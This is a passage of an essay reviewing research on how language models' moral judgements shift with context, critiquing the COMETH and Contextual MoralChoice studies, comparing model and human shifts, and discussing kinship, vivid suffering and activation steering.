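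The paper has a similar example about a father who steals food for his starving children. The features marked as present include "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall" and "snacks from cafeteria". The scenario doesn't specify where he got the food, and he is unlikely to have taken it from all four places. A careful reader would reject most of these features, though Morlat and colleagues think a human would mark the features in much the same way.

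Perhaps 10 of the 17 participants supported the farmer because some of them also imagined an armed attacker. The feature would then help explain their answers even though it is false of the scenario. COMETH can't separate these possibilities because it has no record of what participants believed about the stranger. The researchers could have found out by asking participants whether they thought he was armed.

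### Changing one part of a dilemma

COMETH's scenarios differ from one another in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, instead take a dilemma and change one part of it. Their collection, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 basic dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule or keep it. In one of them, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The dilemma has three variations:

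- **Consequentialist.** Killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang.
- **Emotional.** The hostages' terrified screams can be heard on a recording.
- **Relational.** The hostages are your family.

Not every dilemma suits all three. The collection has 269 consequentialist variations, 138 emotional ones and 178 relational ones.

Sauter and Schirmer put each version to 22 language models 60 times, changing the form of the question and the order of the options. They measured the effect of a variation as the probability that a model broke the rule in the variation minus the probability that it did so in the basic dilemma. If a model chose to kill the leader in 15 of 60 answers to the basic version and 21 of 60 to the relational one, the shift would be 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Most models shifted by an average of 5 to 15 percentage points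 towards breaking the rule. Models that usually kept the rules in the basic dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

However, all the variations were designed to favour breaking the rule. None adds a reason to keep it, such as that the gang will probably release the hostages tomorrow. The results therefore don't show whether the models respond to reasons on both sides or just lean towards whichever option gets an extra argument.

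The consequentialist variation was also meant to draw attention to consequences without changing them. But in the hostage case it adds a new benefit, the prevention of further crimes. Anyone who cares about consequences should find the killing easier to justify after learning this, so the shift is partly an ordinary response to new information.

The models tested were those available in November 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, along with older models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Newer models have since appeared, such as Claude Opus 4.7, which Goel and Gurevych tested for privacy leaks. Their performance is hard to predict because sensitivity to context tended to fall in OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models but rise in newer open ones. Neither this paper nor the one on COMETH cites information ethics.

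### How people's shifts compare

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each. The table compares the average shifts for people and models. The figures for the models come from the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations, so the people and the models did not judge the same set.

| | Relational | Emotional | Consequentialist |
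|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| 15 open models | 0.048 | 0.058 | 0.111 |
| 7 closed models | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.091 |

On average, the models responded most to consequences and least to kinship, while people did the reverse. But the order among people is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two shifts overlap a great deal (0.05 to 0.19 for kinship and 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences). Sauter and Schirmer suggest that consequences may have had a smaller effect partly because participants were told to go with their gut feeling, and consequences take more thought to weigh. Most participants were European and under 35.

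A model that agreed with people about the basic dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers in the same cases as they did. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, on 65% of the basic dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training, agreed on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's emotional shifts correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than GPT-4o mini's did (0.50). A test that used only the basic dilemmas could therefore miss a model that agrees the nurse should give the antibiotic but still recommends it after the man has refused.

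These correlations are unreliable, though. If the survey divided people evenly, about 33 saw each version of a dilemma, so the standard error of each dilemma's shift is about 0.12, as large as the average shift. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to be about 0.45 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and only 6 of the 66 reported correlations reach that level. The survey gives some reason to test basic verdicts and shifts separately, but it is weak evidence about which models shift as people do.

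### Facts and wording

A model's sensitivity to context is useful only if its verdicts change mostly in response to facts. Its verdict on the injection should change if the question adds that the man refused, but not if the question calls the prescriber a "physician" instead of a "doctor".

Morlat and colleagues gave Qwen the same 50 euthanasia scenarios with five different instructions. It matched the most common human answer in 5 scenarios (10%) with two of the instructions and in 12 (24%) with another. At least seven of its verdicts on the same patients therefore changed, though some of this could be random variation between runs. Sauter and Schirmer cite other research in which trivial formatting changes altered models' moral judgements.

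The wording of the instructions also caused some difficulty. One asked whether the action was acceptable or wrong, but required the answer "support", "blame" or "neutral". The nurse who injected the drug from the mislabelled vial did something wrong without being to blame, and none of the three answers expresses that. The human participants had the same difficulty, since they had to judge whether an action was permissible by choosing whether to blame or support it.

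Sauter and Schirmer reduce the effect of wording by averaging over different forms of the question. This doesn't remove the effect of wording in the dilemma, and they acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes. Suppose a model's answer shifts by 0.06 when the hostages are your family, and by 0.05 when the gang's leader drives a green car. Very little of the first shift would then be due to kinship. Adding a sentence about a car to each dilemma would be an easy way to check.

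### From judgements to moral relevance

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that judgements change with context, which doesn't establish that they should. Someone who wants to infer that a feature matters morally needs an argument such as this:

1. People judge an action more favourably when the feature is present.
2. Under the conditions of the survey, people's judgements respond only to features that are morally relevant.
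3. So the feature is morally relevant.

The data support the first step. The second would be more plausible if the participants had thought carefully, knew the relevant facts and would stand by their answers on reflection, but they were following their first intuition. Researchers could show the same people both versions of a dilemma side by side and ask whether the difference should affect the verdict. If most said it shouldn't, the shift would be a bias by their own standards.

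The size of the shifts is also a reason for caution. In the basic dilemmas, about 57% of answers favoured breaking the rule, and the relational variation raised this to 69%. The average clearly changed, but this doesn't show that people agree about the importance of kinship. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgement as an ideal for models to copy.

### Kinship

Some philosophers would regard the relational shift as a mistake. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if you could save either Archbishop Fénelon or his chambermaid from a fire, you should save the archbishop because he would do more good, even if the chambermaid were your own mother. Bernard Williams rejected this kind of impartiality. He thought that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and who stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife, has "one thought too many". A utilitarian could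 take a position between these two and say that kinship matters indirectly, because children do better when their parents give them special care.

The average shift is compatible with all three views, but the individual dilemmas are a little more informative. Sauter and Schirmer report that people's answers changed little when a family tie didn't override a professional duty. This suggests that people weren't simply favouring relatives whenever they could, and it fits holism about reasons. It is only modest evidence that their judgements were right, though, because people can also learn which kinds of favouritism others will tolerate.

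It also matters who bears the burden of helping. You may be entitled to spend your savings on your brother's treatment instead of a stranger's, but not to take another patient's medicine for him. Similarly, the gang leader's claim not to be killed is no weaker because his hostages are related to you. Someone who believes in special duties to family could therefore accept that you have a stronger reason to rescue these hostages but deny that this makes killing him more permissible. An average over 178 relational variations can't separate kinship's effect on your reason to help from its effect on whether you may harm someone else to do so.

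### Vivid suffering

The screams on the recording raise a different problem. For a utilitarian, the hostages' suffering counts in full whether it is described vividly, plainly or not at all. Two patients in equal pain have an equal claim to the last dose of morphine, even if one describes the pain better. Even David Hume, who based morality on sympathy, thought that we correct our moral judgements for our stronger feelings about people close to us.

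But a vivid description can also correct a mistake. Someone who reads only that a gang has taken hostages may give the hostages' fear less weight than she thinks it deserves, and hearing the screams may correct this. The survey can't show whether the emotional variation corrected people's judgements or distorted them. A better test would state the same amount of suffering in both versions and change only how vividly it is described, so that any remaining shift in judgement would be due to the vividness.

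Vivid details can also shift a judgement either way. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier research in which vivid descriptions of the harm done by breaking a rule made people more inclined to keep it, while vivid descriptions of the suffering that breaking it would relieve made them less inclined. A writer could accurately describe the same situation by focusing on the hostages screaming or on the gang leader begging for his life. If these descriptions move the verdict in different directions, whoever writes the scenario has some control over the answer, as does whoever chooses the level of abstraction.

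Sauter and Schirmer found a way to adjust such effects in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the basic dilemmas and a variation, took a weighted average of the differences, and added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered. They estimate that subtracting about 3.4 times the average relational difference would reduce the average effect of kinship to zero. The adjustments they tried lowered the model's scores on tests of general ability by one to three percentage points.

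A hospital might use this method to stop a program from favouring patients whose suffering is described vividly. The developer of a personal assistant might keep the effect of kinship, because the user has a family. Both would first have to decide which effects are biases, and they couldn't decide that only from knowing how much each effect changes the average person's judgement.
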